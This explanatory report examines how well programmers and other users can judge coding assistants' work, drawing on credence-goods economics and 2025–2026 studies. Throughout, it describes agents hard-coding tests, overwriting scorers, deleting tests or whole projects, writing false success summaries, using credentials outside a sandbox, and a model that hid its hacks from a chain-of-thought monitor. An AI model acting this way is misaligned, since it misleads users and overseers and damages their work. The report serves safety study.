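# Programmers as judges of coding assistants, and what user feedback is worth as a safety signal

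## What does a user need in order to judge an assistant's work?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes software on request. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Early coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. A coding agent edits files, runs commands, and tests its changes by itself, then hands back the work with a summary of what it did. Programmers were the first people to use these systems in large numbers, and they could read the code, run it, and notice when something that looked finished was not.

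Companies that develop AI assistants use user feedback (ratings, accepted or rejected output, complaints, reports) to train later versions. They can also treat it as a safety signal, meaning evidence that a deployed system behaves harmfully or deceptively. Both practices assume that users can tell good work from bad. That is at least plausible for a programmer using a coding assistant, but much less so for a patient asking about a lump or a saver asking about a pension.

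### A function that passes its tests

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a function, a small named piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output. This one should take a year and return whether it is a leap year. The rule is that 4 must divide the year, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The request comes with three unit tests, automatic checks that run the function on one input and compare the result with the right one. The years 2024 and 2000 must give "true" and 2023 must give "false". The assistant returns this:

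```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 2024 or year == 2000:
        return True
    return False
```

All three tests pass, but the function contains no rule about leap years and gives the wrong answer for 2020, 2028 and every other leap year except the two in the tests.

Programmers call this special-casing, which means writing code that returns the answers the tests expect instead of solving the general problem. It is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task the measure stands for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, defines reward hacking as optimising a reward signal at the expense of what the designer intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes hard-coding from special-casing in a passage from its Claude 4 documentation that Taucher (2025) copied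 into an online forum. There, hard-coding means outputting the expected values directly, and special-casing means writing a solution that is not general enough. By these definitions the function above is hard-coding, though the wider sense of special-casing covers both.

Now suppose the assistant had instead written the single line `return year % 4 == 0`, which is true whenever 4 divides the year. This is a real attempt at the rule and also passes all three tests, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. A fault like this is a silent defect, meaning one that passes the visible checks and can be found only by inspection or further testing. The correct function, the careless one and the special-casing one all produce the same test results.

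The line between a poor attempt and a cheat is sometimes blurry. Gabor and colleagues show a program that tries every possibility when the input is 3 or less and prints 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably have the answer 0. They class this as a "heuristic solution", undesirable but not outright reward hacking. On their 145 well-specified problems, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running a 2025 model, produced heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time, about ten times as often as hard-coded answers (2.1%).

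A programmer who asked for the leap-year function and opens the file can spot the special-casing version in a few seconds, even if she is hazy about the century rule, because it contains two literal years where the code should work for any year. A person who cannot program sees a message that the tests passed, or perhaps a form where she can type a year and get an answer. She might still catch the special-casing version by trying it out. It is wrong for 47 of the 199 years from 1901 to 2099, so one year picked at random from that range exposes it about 24% of the time, and five picks expose it about 74% of the time, provided she knows the right answer for each. The careless version is harder to catch because it is right for every year in that range, so trying dates from a normal lifetime will not reveal the fault. Someone who knows the century rule and reads the line will find it, but a programmer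 who has forgotten the rule may well not, since the code looks reasonable.

Besides reading the code, programmers can hold back some tests so that the agent cannot write code to fit them. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the cases for each problem (ten at most) and found that this usually exposed hard-coded answers. In three cases, though, a heuristic passed the hidden tests as well, because the problem's test cases were badly spread. *ImpossibleBench*, another benchmark, alters a test so that it contradicts the written task, for instance by demanding that 7 not be prime, and then counts every pass as a cheat. Agents cheated by special-casing the tests, rewriting them, storing a count of earlier calls and varying the answer accordingly, or redefining what "equal" means so that any comparison came out true. Someone who read only the function might miss that last trick. All of these checks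 need somebody who can write a test or knows where to look.

An assistant also describes its work, and the description can be false even when the user can see the code. A false report is a statement by an agent about its own work that the record of that work contradicts or does not support. Faked success is the broader term for work presented as done when it is not, whether through gamed tests or a false report. Neither term implies anything about intent.

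Anthropic published an example in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document that describes its tests of the model. The model made a program seven times faster by legitimate means, then broke some of the program's tests with further changes. It got them to pass by adding a block of code labelled "SPECIAL HACK", which overwrote the results whenever the input had the exact dimensions used in the test. The final version ran slower than the earlier, legitimate one. In its closing summary, the model mentioned "some hacks" for specific test cases but called the result "much faster". The word "hacks" would make a programmer stop, but a reader who does not know what a test case is has little reason to. Programmers met several such cases in their own work in 2025, and developers still test for the behaviour. Anthropic measured how often Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, used a ready-made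 answer it had found and did not tell the user. It did so less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5.

### Five conditions for judging well

Catching the bad leap-year function depended on several conditions, and a user can meet some of them without the others. A good judge of an assistant's work knows what a right answer looks like, can inspect the work, soon learns whether it failed, suffers the consequences if it did, and has a way to tell the developer.

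Some of these needs depend on whether the user is an expert, with training in the field the output belongs to, or a lay user, without it. The labels are relative to the task, so a surgeon who asks for a script to sort her files is a lay user, and so is a programmer who asks about a rash. Many users fall somewhere in between. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who write programs for their research, found that less experienced respondents had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more than roughly four years of experience had more confidence in themselves. The survey's finding is about confidence, which may not track skill.

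**Knowing what a right answer looks like** mostly takes expertise. Everyone knows something about leap years, but few people know much about the parts of software that do not show on the screen. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) describes AI-built software as "demo-complete" but incomplete as engineering, with its assumptions about security and data protection left implicit. A lay user can see that a login page works, but a programmer knows to ask where the passwords go. Even when a failure is obvious, a lay user may not know what the correct behaviour would be. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, reports that people who are not developers quickly get stuck on errors they cannot diagnose. Programmers can misjudge code too. The experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that when a machine-written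 statement was wrong, programmers judged it correctly only about half the time.

A user's **ability to inspect the work** depends on both the field and the user's expertise. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part in your car to put the old one in the trunk. The old part proves that he replaced something, but only a customer who can examine it also learns whether it needed replacing. Software always comes with an equivalent of the old part, because the code is available to read, and usually so are the tests and a log of the commands the agent ran. A patient can also read a medical answer, but the grounds for it lie in studies and clinical experience that she does not have in front of her.

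Users who are able to check an assistant's work may not do so. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI before running an experiment on programmers. One described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Another said they did not go through the agent's work unless something failed. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is.

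**Learning soon whether the work failed** depends mainly on the field. Anyone can run a program, and a crash is as visible to a lay user as to an expert. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for their experiment partly because researchers can test objectively whether code is correct. In the survey of scientists, over half reported running generated code to evaluate it. But running code doesn't reveal every failure, and in many other fields the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the work. The economist Emons gives the standard examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. New brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels fine. Even after good care, a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt.

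**Bearing the consequences of failure** gives the user a reason to check the assistant's work. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said they would not use AI output directly when a task mattered, and several admitted accepting low-stakes output more or less unread. Who bears the consequences depends on the field and on who works for whom, and has little to do with expertise. A patient bears them in her own body, while a programmer shares them with an employer and with the people whose data the software holds. Someone who builds an app with an assistant may give the assistant top marks and publish the app with a security hole that causes her customers to lose their data.

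**Having a channel to the developer** depends mostly on the product. In a coding tool, the user's corrections, rejections, failure reports and interruptions are recorded in the session log, which helps if the developer keeps and reads logs. Expertise makes this feedback more useful. An engineer can work out what to fix from "It returns fixed values for 2000 and 2024" but learns very little from "it doesn't work", and a user who never saw the fault reports nothing. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews research on the practice of having an AI write software and judging it by whether it seems to work, without reading the code. It summarises an economic model of this effect in open-source software, which volunteers maintain largely for recognition. The typical vibe coder in the model reads neither the generated code nor the packages it uses, and so files no bug reports. The model is theoretical and concerns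 volunteer maintainers, not AI companies, but the same reasoning seems to apply to both.

A user with enough knowledge to judge the work can catch a fault before it does harm if she can inspect the work, or afterwards if the outcome is quick and visible. Bearing the consequences of a fault gives her only a motive to find and report it, and a feedback channel lets her report only what she has already noticed. A developer who receives no complaints therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the work was good, whether nobody could judge it, or whether nobody bothered to report a problem.

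### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by looking at it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge, or can judge only at great expense, even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are common examples.

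*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two slightly different ways later writers use the term "credence good". In some work, the customer does not know what she needs but can observe whether her problem went away. In other work, she knows what she wants but cannot observe whether she got it, as when a label promises that a farmer used no pesticides. Assistants raise both difficulties. A patient may not know which test she needs, while the person with the leap-year function knows what she needs but cannot see that she did not get it.

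Whether something is a search, experience or credence good depends partly on the customer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself, such as a patient with a medical education, may have no credence problem. Similarly, the leap-year function is at worst an experience good for a programmer, because he can run it on a few more years. If he reads the code before accepting it, it is closer to a search good. For a lay user who sees only the message that the tests passed, and whose program never handles a year the function gets wrong, it remains a credence good.

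Some evidence suggests that sellers treat expert customers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, citing Emons, describe a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons may recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them, but the study doesn't prove this, because physicians may also be healthier than average or more wary of surgery for reasons of their own. Since the comparison group included physicians' families, the study also suggests that a lay person can do nearly as well by having an expert to ask.

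Dulleck and Kerschbamer's list of problems in markets where the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs applies fairly well to coding assistants. Undertreatment means that the customer needs a thorough job and gets a lesser one, such as a function that handles only special cases when a general one is needed. Overcharging means that the customer pays for work that nobody did, and an agent's false report that it ran the tests is close to that. Overtreatment means unnecessary repair, and the nearest equivalent might be an agent that rewrites half a program to fix one line. But the mechanic in these models knows what the car needs and profits by hiding it, whereas an assistant can produce the same results with no such motive, and sometimes without any sign in the record that the work is unfinished.

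*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which puts language models in the role of the expert seller, starts from a standard model with no guarantees of any kind. A self-interested seller does best by always supplying the cheap treatment and charging the price of the expensive one, and customers know this. Let *h* be the chance that a customer has a big problem, which the cheap treatment will not fix, *V* the value to her of having the problem solved, and *p* the price. Her expected gain is then (1 − *h*)*V* − *p*. With the paper's numbers, competition drives the price down to 3, at which she expects to gain 2, against 1.6 if she stays away. So she buys, even though the treatment will fail whenever her problem is big. Similarly, a person may sensibly keep using an assistant that fails her on every hard question. Her continued use shows that the assistant is worth having on average,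 but gives the developer no information about how it handles hard questions.

Software was a credence good long before AI could write it, which is why the title of the 2006 article lists computer specialists with doctors and mechanics. A shop owner who commissioned a stock-keeping program in 1995 was as unable to judge the code as a vibe coder is today. Early users of coding assistants were unusual among customers of expert services because most of them were programmers themselves.

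### How four groups of users compare

The entries below are rough estimates of how well programmers, patients, legal clients and savers meet the five conditions. They are based on the reasoning above, not on measurements.

| | Programmer with a coding assistant | Patient with a medical assistant | Client with a legal assistant | Saver with a financial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what a right answer looks like | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | For the arithmetic, less for the advice |
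| Can inspect the work | Yes: code, tests, logs | Can read the answer, not weigh the grounds | Can look up a cited case, not judge whether it applies | Can check fees and sums |
| Learns soon whether it failed | In minutes if it crashes, perhaps never if the defect is silent | In days to years, and many illnesses pass anyway | When a dispute or deadline arrives, if one does | After years, with luck mixed in |
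| Bears the cost of failure | In part, with employer and customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late |
| Has a channel to the developer | Pushback during the work, plus ratings | Rating on the day; later harm goes to a doctor | Rating on the day; later harm goes to a lawyer | Rating on the day; later losses may go unreported |

The people who bear the consequences of an assistant's mistakes most fully are the least able to judge its work. A patient has every reason to want a correct answer but few ways to recognise one, and she will probably rate the conversation before she could know whether the answer was right. If the table is right, her rating reflects how clear and reassuring the answer was, and whatever she learns months later reaches her doctor and not the company that made the assistant.

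Parts of the table could easily be wrong. Lay users may judge answers better than it suggests, because they can ask a second assistant or a relative who is a nurse, or notice that an answer contradicts itself. The programmer's column looks the most reliable but may be the most exaggerated. Its entries describe checks a programmer can do, and a programmer with a deadline may skip these checks if the agent has been right twenty times in a row.

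## Who noticed when coding models faked success in 2025?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, an independent testing group and many programmers all described coding agents that passed tests without doing the task. The problem became public almost as soon as it appeared, and a natural explanation is that the customers were programmers, who noticed the cheating. This is an interpretation, not a published finding. In a comment under *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post that collects cases, one reader made a similar point. The commenter wrote that models were not yet far beyond humans at coding, so people could still spot most of the cheating with enough effort.

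The people who noticed need not have been customers, though. Developers' staff could search training transcripts, which fully recorded what a model wrote and did, and outside evaluators ran the models on their own tasks. Customers saw only their own sessions. If the faking was caught quickly because users were experts, customers should sometimes have noticed it first, or found things that the developers and evaluators missed.

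### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company reports that the model, when working as a coding agent, occasionally wrote special cases to pass tests. Sometimes it changed the tests to match its own output. Typically it tried several general solutions first and debugged them when they failed, adding special cases only after repeated failures. It often, though not always, marked the special case with a comment in the code.

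Anthropic traced this faking of success to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Some training tasks had evidently rewarded code that only appeared to work.

According to Anthropic, automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found the behaviour in training transcripts. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after many attempts in particular agentic settings. Anthropic doesn't say who the testers were or how many took part, and the account reflects well on its own monitoring, but the explanation is believable. In a separate check, Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's written reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking, although it had first discovered some of the behaviour through this kind of monitoring. If the classifiers missed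 nothing, the rate on prompts like those was probably below about 0.03%. A tester making everyday requests would have been very unlikely to see it, however well she could read code.

Before launch, Anthropic reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. It also advised companies that build coding tools to ask for robust, general solutions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It suggested that they watch for long runs of editing and testing on a single file, comments that mention tests, and unexpected changes to test files, all of which an attentive programmer would also look for.

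So customers received a written warning on the day they received the model, although most of them probably never opened the system card.

### OpenAI's monitor

In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described reward hacking by a reasoning model that was still in training. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it acts or answers. The researchers used a second language model to monitor the chain of thought for signs of cheating, and it caught many cases.

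The model's tasks were to edit a partly finished codebase until all its unit tests passed. One example in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* began with an error involving Pandas, a widely used data-handling library. The agent wrote a stub, or dummy file, so that the tests would run. It then replaced 19 other files with stubs until every test passed. Customers played no part in finding this because they did not yet have the model. The post's author suspected but could not confirm that it was an early version of o3 or o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April.

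OpenAI also tried penalising the model whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. The model stopped mentioning its hacks but hacked only slightly less often. A developer who trains against its best detector can therefore lose that detector without fixing the problem. Whoever reads the code would then have to find the cheating.

### What METR saw from outside

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, found reward hacking in an early version of o3 that it tested before release. It published the details in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On HCAST, a broad set of software and research tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks, it hacked in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run.

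METR offered several possible reasons for the gap. The RE-Bench agent could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may also have suggested the idea of doing so. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different. If any of these explains the gap, a single "rate of reward hacking" for a model is nearly meaningless without a description of the task.

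In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it. The code also switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

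METR found these cases in two ways. RE-Bench scores have no fixed ceiling, so its staff looked for implausibly high ones and read those runs. Where they found cheating, they read every run of that kind of task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. HCAST scores stop at 1, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest success. There METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious transcripts for a person to review. When METR tried both methods on runs from an older model, they found five hacks in total. Checking high scores found three of the five, and the model's review found four. METR concluded that its counts might be serious underestimates.

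A customer can do very little of this. She has one run of her task and no distribution of scores to compare it with. Even METR needed OpenAI's help to see the model's reasoning. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries and shared 25 of the chains of thought with METR, the 15 with the highest scores and 10 picked at random.

Even so, METR thought the hacks were easy to spot. When the hacked code did not work, people could generally tell by glancing at it or using the program a little. The model also described its strategy openly in its output. When METR showed o3 its plan to copy the scorer's answer and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

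METR's remark only partly supports the idea that people noticed the faked success because the users were experts, since lay users can try out a program too. METR could also describe only the hacks it had caught, so its sample leans towards the obvious ones.

METR expected review to get harder and warned that it might lose confidence in its manual checks of flagged runs, because some cases already required familiarity with the task and careful reading. Telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes knowledge of the field, even when a computer can score the result. METR also worried that if developers trained away only the hacks they could recognise, the subtle ones would remain.

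Outsiders did notice first in one case. Sakana AI had built an agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, to make programs for graphics chips run faster by rewriting them. Its checking script ran the original program, then the rewritten one, and compared their answers. One rewritten program did no work and reused memory where the original had left its answer, so the two always matched. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, Sakana missed this and a few other hacks, and independent researchers found them after the company released the agent and its programs. This is the best evidence from 2025 that expert readers catch what a developer overlooks. But the case is unusual, because Sakana had published the programs with a striking claim about their speed, which gave specialists a reason to examine them closely.

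### What customers added

Complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet began within weeks of its release. Many came from users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant that can run models from several companies. In *Claude-3.7 doesn't follow instructions and is too autonomous* (2025), posted in mid-March, a user reported that the agent altered other parts of the program despite being told to keep its changes minimal. Another user wrote, in *Destructive Behavior of Cursor with Sonnet 3.7 Agent*, that the agent had twice deleted an entire project. In a third post, *we've accidentally deleted a large portion of the code*, a user copied lines from the agent's log and asked the company whether it tracks this fault internally.

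These complaints are mostly about agents causing damage or disobeying instructions, and users needed little expertise to notice that a project had been deleted. The closest any of them comes to faked success is in the complaint about deleted projects, where the agent could not get a function to work and told the user that the function was not needed.

Some users did complain about gamed tests. Many Claude Code users reported on X that it regularly gamed them, according to a forum post that collected reward hacks. In an online discussion titled *Fabricated 4,000 fake user profiles to cover up the deletion*, an anonymous commenter wrote that Claude had "fixed" some failing tests by commenting them out, so they no longer ran. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning was the cause, which is also Anthropic's explanation. Neither source shows how common the problem was.

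*that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) is a programmer's fuller account of events in autumn 2025. He first caught Claude removing a single assertion, a line in a test that states what must be true. The next day it deleted a whole test file. The day after that, he stopped it just before it ran a command that would have deleted everything with "test" in its name.

He then opened five new sessions and asked each why this kept happening. Four gave nearly the same answer, that his standing instructions made every test the agent's responsibility and treated even one failing test as close to failure of the project. Deleting a failing test would be one way to avoid that outcome. He no longer had the logs and was paraphrasing, and a model's account of why it did something is weak evidence about the cause. But he could test the explanation by rewriting the instructions and seeing whether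 the deletions stopped.

The developers' tests were unlikely to produce the particular instructions of one user and the three-day escalation seen in this episode. It also took place months after Anthropic had announced that newer models gamed tests much less. Customers' reports showed that the behaviour occurred in ordinary work and sometimes suggested what set it off. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's model in training and o3, however, the developer or the evaluator noticed the behaviour before customers did.

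The order of discovery doesn't show what would have happened without the developers' monitoring. Programmers might well have worked out within a month or two that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed tests, but it is hard to tell because Anthropic had already told them what to look for. The record is also biased, because a developer that finds a fault before release can publish it on release day, while a fault that only customers found may sit in a support queue.

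Programming expertise mattered in all of this, but much of it came from people employed to check the models' work. METR's reviewers had to read code, and Anthropic, while working on its next models, set up a group of reviewers and trained them specifically to recognise reward hacks. Faked success was also easier to detect because a computer can score code, so METR could search for suspicious scores and Anthropic could run its models' solutions against hidden tests.

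Another explanation for the wave of reports is that models faked success more often in coding. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that developers may have given their reasoning models more reinforcement learning in programming than in nearly any other field. It also says the models might be doing the same thing in many other settings without anybody talking about it. If so, the programmers' complaints mainly show where users can recognize the problem.

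### How the measured rates changed

Anthropic published its next system card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. It reported that hard-coding had fallen by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic credited better monitoring during training, the trained reviewers, and training tasks that were harder to cheat on. It also built new tests for the behaviour and ran them throughout training as an early warning.

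One of these tests uses tasks that look like ordinary requests to Claude Code but cannot be done honestly, for instance because a unit test contains a mistake. Anthropic ran it with a plain request and again with added instructions to write a general solution, not to hard-code, and to say so if the task was unreasonable. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a classifier found hacking.

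| Model | Plain request | With instructions against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 52% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 45% | 12.5% |

In February 2025, Anthropic advised toolmakers to ask for general solutions in the system prompt. The top row shows that a request of this kind made no difference on this test to the model the advice was for. METR similarly found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one task.

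One task in the test asked for a function to compute integrals, and the expected answer in its fourth unit test was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, could not pass the fourth test, and then special-cased all four. Its closing message listed "special cases for the test examples" among the features. Given the stricter instructions, it still special-cased the faulty test and called the solution "reasonably general". Opus 4 also special-cased on the plain request, but noted that the expected value looked wrong. With the stricter instructions, it left its code alone and reported the mistake. A user who could not read the code would have learned of the problem from Opus 4's message in both cases, but would have had only a vague hint from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

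Progress then stalled for a while. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 reported slight regressions on some of the company's tests, and the company expected the model to hack somewhat more in real use than Opus 4. The addendum also repeated a correction to the rate for Opus 4 with instructions, from 5% to 19%, an error nobody outside the company could have seen from the published card.

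The 2026 rows come second-hand, from a summary titled *Reward Hacking* and, for Opus 4.7, from the website AllThings.How. Anthropic may have changed the test in the meantime, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 rows is risky. Every 2026 figure is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with a set of 40 attempts. If the set was that small, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts. Despite these doubts, models from 2026 still gamed a large share of impossible tasks when nobody told them not to.

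False reports seem to have fallen more sharply. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog on Anthropic's card of June 2026, gives results for a test in which a model must summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also more likely to describe a real bug as a "design decision".

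In the reward hacking chapters of its three 2025 cards, Anthropic credits no discovery to user reports. It has publicly thanked customers only for other things. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the customer feedback it says it acted on concerns price, data retention and safeguards. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test in which the model found a way around a rule to help a customer. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic said that testers and customers valued this kind of creative problem solving, but that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking. Users do sometimes notice other problems first. When the quality of Claude Code declined in spring 2026, Anthropic at first could not reproduce what users were describing.

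Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain the agent. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures measure whether a model stays within its bounds, which is related to gaming tests but not the same. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

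That suspicion matters because a model that behaves better when it expects a test will produce reassuring results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or in which direction it went.

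*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment with a planted shortcut, it took the shortcut 34% of the time. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut that to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's rate. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

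The same tests nearly confirmed METR's warning about manual review. When the automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, compared the verdicts with the model's explanations, and assumed the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the solutions did.

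## What do programmers catch in everyday use?

Forum posts show that programmers encountered faked success in ordinary work, but the posts leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong or nobody noticed a problem. Three studies from 2026 use better evidence, the logs of coding-agent sessions that some programmers publish alongside their code. The studies measure how often users object, what they object to, and how much work it takes to fix a problem.

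### Who is in the logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions collected through Entire, an open-source tool that records what the user typed, what the agent answered and which commands it ran. The tool links each log to the resulting commits (saved changes to a project). Users have to switch it on, and the researchers took only logs that users had published with their projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

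*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the first release of SWE-chat with a larger set of chat histories that programmers had exported with a different tool, SpecStory. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also used SWE-chat, to check whether agents report their own work truthfully. Yang, He and colleagues studied complaints that Tang and colleagues had already found, then read a sample of reports whether or not anyone had complained about them.

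| | Baumann and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, January to September 2026 | 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, September 2024 to April 2026 | 339 disputed claims and a separate sample of 435 reports |
| What counts | The user corrects, rejects, reports a failure or interrupts | The user objects that the agent did not do what she asked or meant | The agent's claim goes beyond its own record or contradicts it |
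| Who sorts the cases | A small language model | A large language model, with checks by people | Two researchers |

Because the studies share so many sessions, agreement between them is weak confirmation. They also share a bias in who takes part, since people who install a tool to record their agent's work probably watch the agent more closely than most people do. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the project in which Entire's staff build the tool, and company code is missing altogether. Sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent wrote are also missing, because a log is published only if there is a commit.

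Nobody knows how many of these people program for a living. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by how the user behaved and found that the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who gives precise technical instructions, notices small faults and keeps to one goal. This label doesn't show that a user is a professional, because a language model, GPT-5.4, assigned it from a timeline of the session without knowing the user's job. The model was instructed to prefer "expert nitpicker" to "other" whenever the user made specific technical demands, even if the user seldom corrected anything. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 69 of 100 sessions. Labels also varied between sessions, and a user's most common type matched only about three quarters of that user's sessions. Still, these users publish code and installed a logging tool for coding agents, so they can very probably program.

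### How often they push back

Pushback is any correction, rejection, failure report or interruption by the user that appears in the session log. Baumann and colleagues found pushback on 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, which supplied most of the data. Interruptions accounted for only a few percentage points of that. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

This doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was bad. The small model that labelled the prompts agreed with people on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 cases out of 100, while two people labelling separately agreed in 85 out of 90. The definition is also broad. A prompt counts as a correction even if the user has changed her mind ("on second thought, skip the tests") or is supplying a fact the agent was missing. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback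 only if the person reacts against the agent's work or claims, and excludes messages that add information the agent could not have had. The same sessions would presumably give a lower rate under that rule.

The kinds of work that draw the most pushback are a better clue to what users notice. Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic and found that the pushback rate was highest, at 74%, for work on the visible parts of an application and for debugging version-control records. Most of the version-control prompts came from Entire's own project, so that result may have little bearing on other users. The result for visible parts is easier to explain, since users can see a misplaced button as soon as the page loads. But agents may also be worse at that kind of work.

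Security flaws are hard to notice just by using a program. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner over the code before and after each commit and counted the new weaknesses. It found 0.47 per thousand lines in sessions where the agent had written at least 99% of the committed code, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. The study calls the agent-written sessions vibe coding, whether or not the user read the code. A third of the findings came from one rule, which flags build scripts that refer to outside components by a label their owner can later change, so much of the fourfold gap may come from a single habit of the agents. Even so, users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session.

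Users can also object by deleting the code. In the September 2026 data, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into commits, up from 44.3% in April. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most deletions were real rejections. The mix of agents and projects changed a good deal after April, so the rise might not mean that agents have improved. Survival is an ambiguous sign in any case. In the April data, users kept 59% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions and 38% in sessions where both sides wrote code, and Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had done better work or users had checked it less carefully.

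### What they object to

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session and pick out every episode in which a developer objected that the agent had departed from what she asked or meant. The same model then checked the 29,896 candidates and removed almost half, some because the developer had not complained and others because the log did not make clear whether the agent was at fault. Two experts read 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

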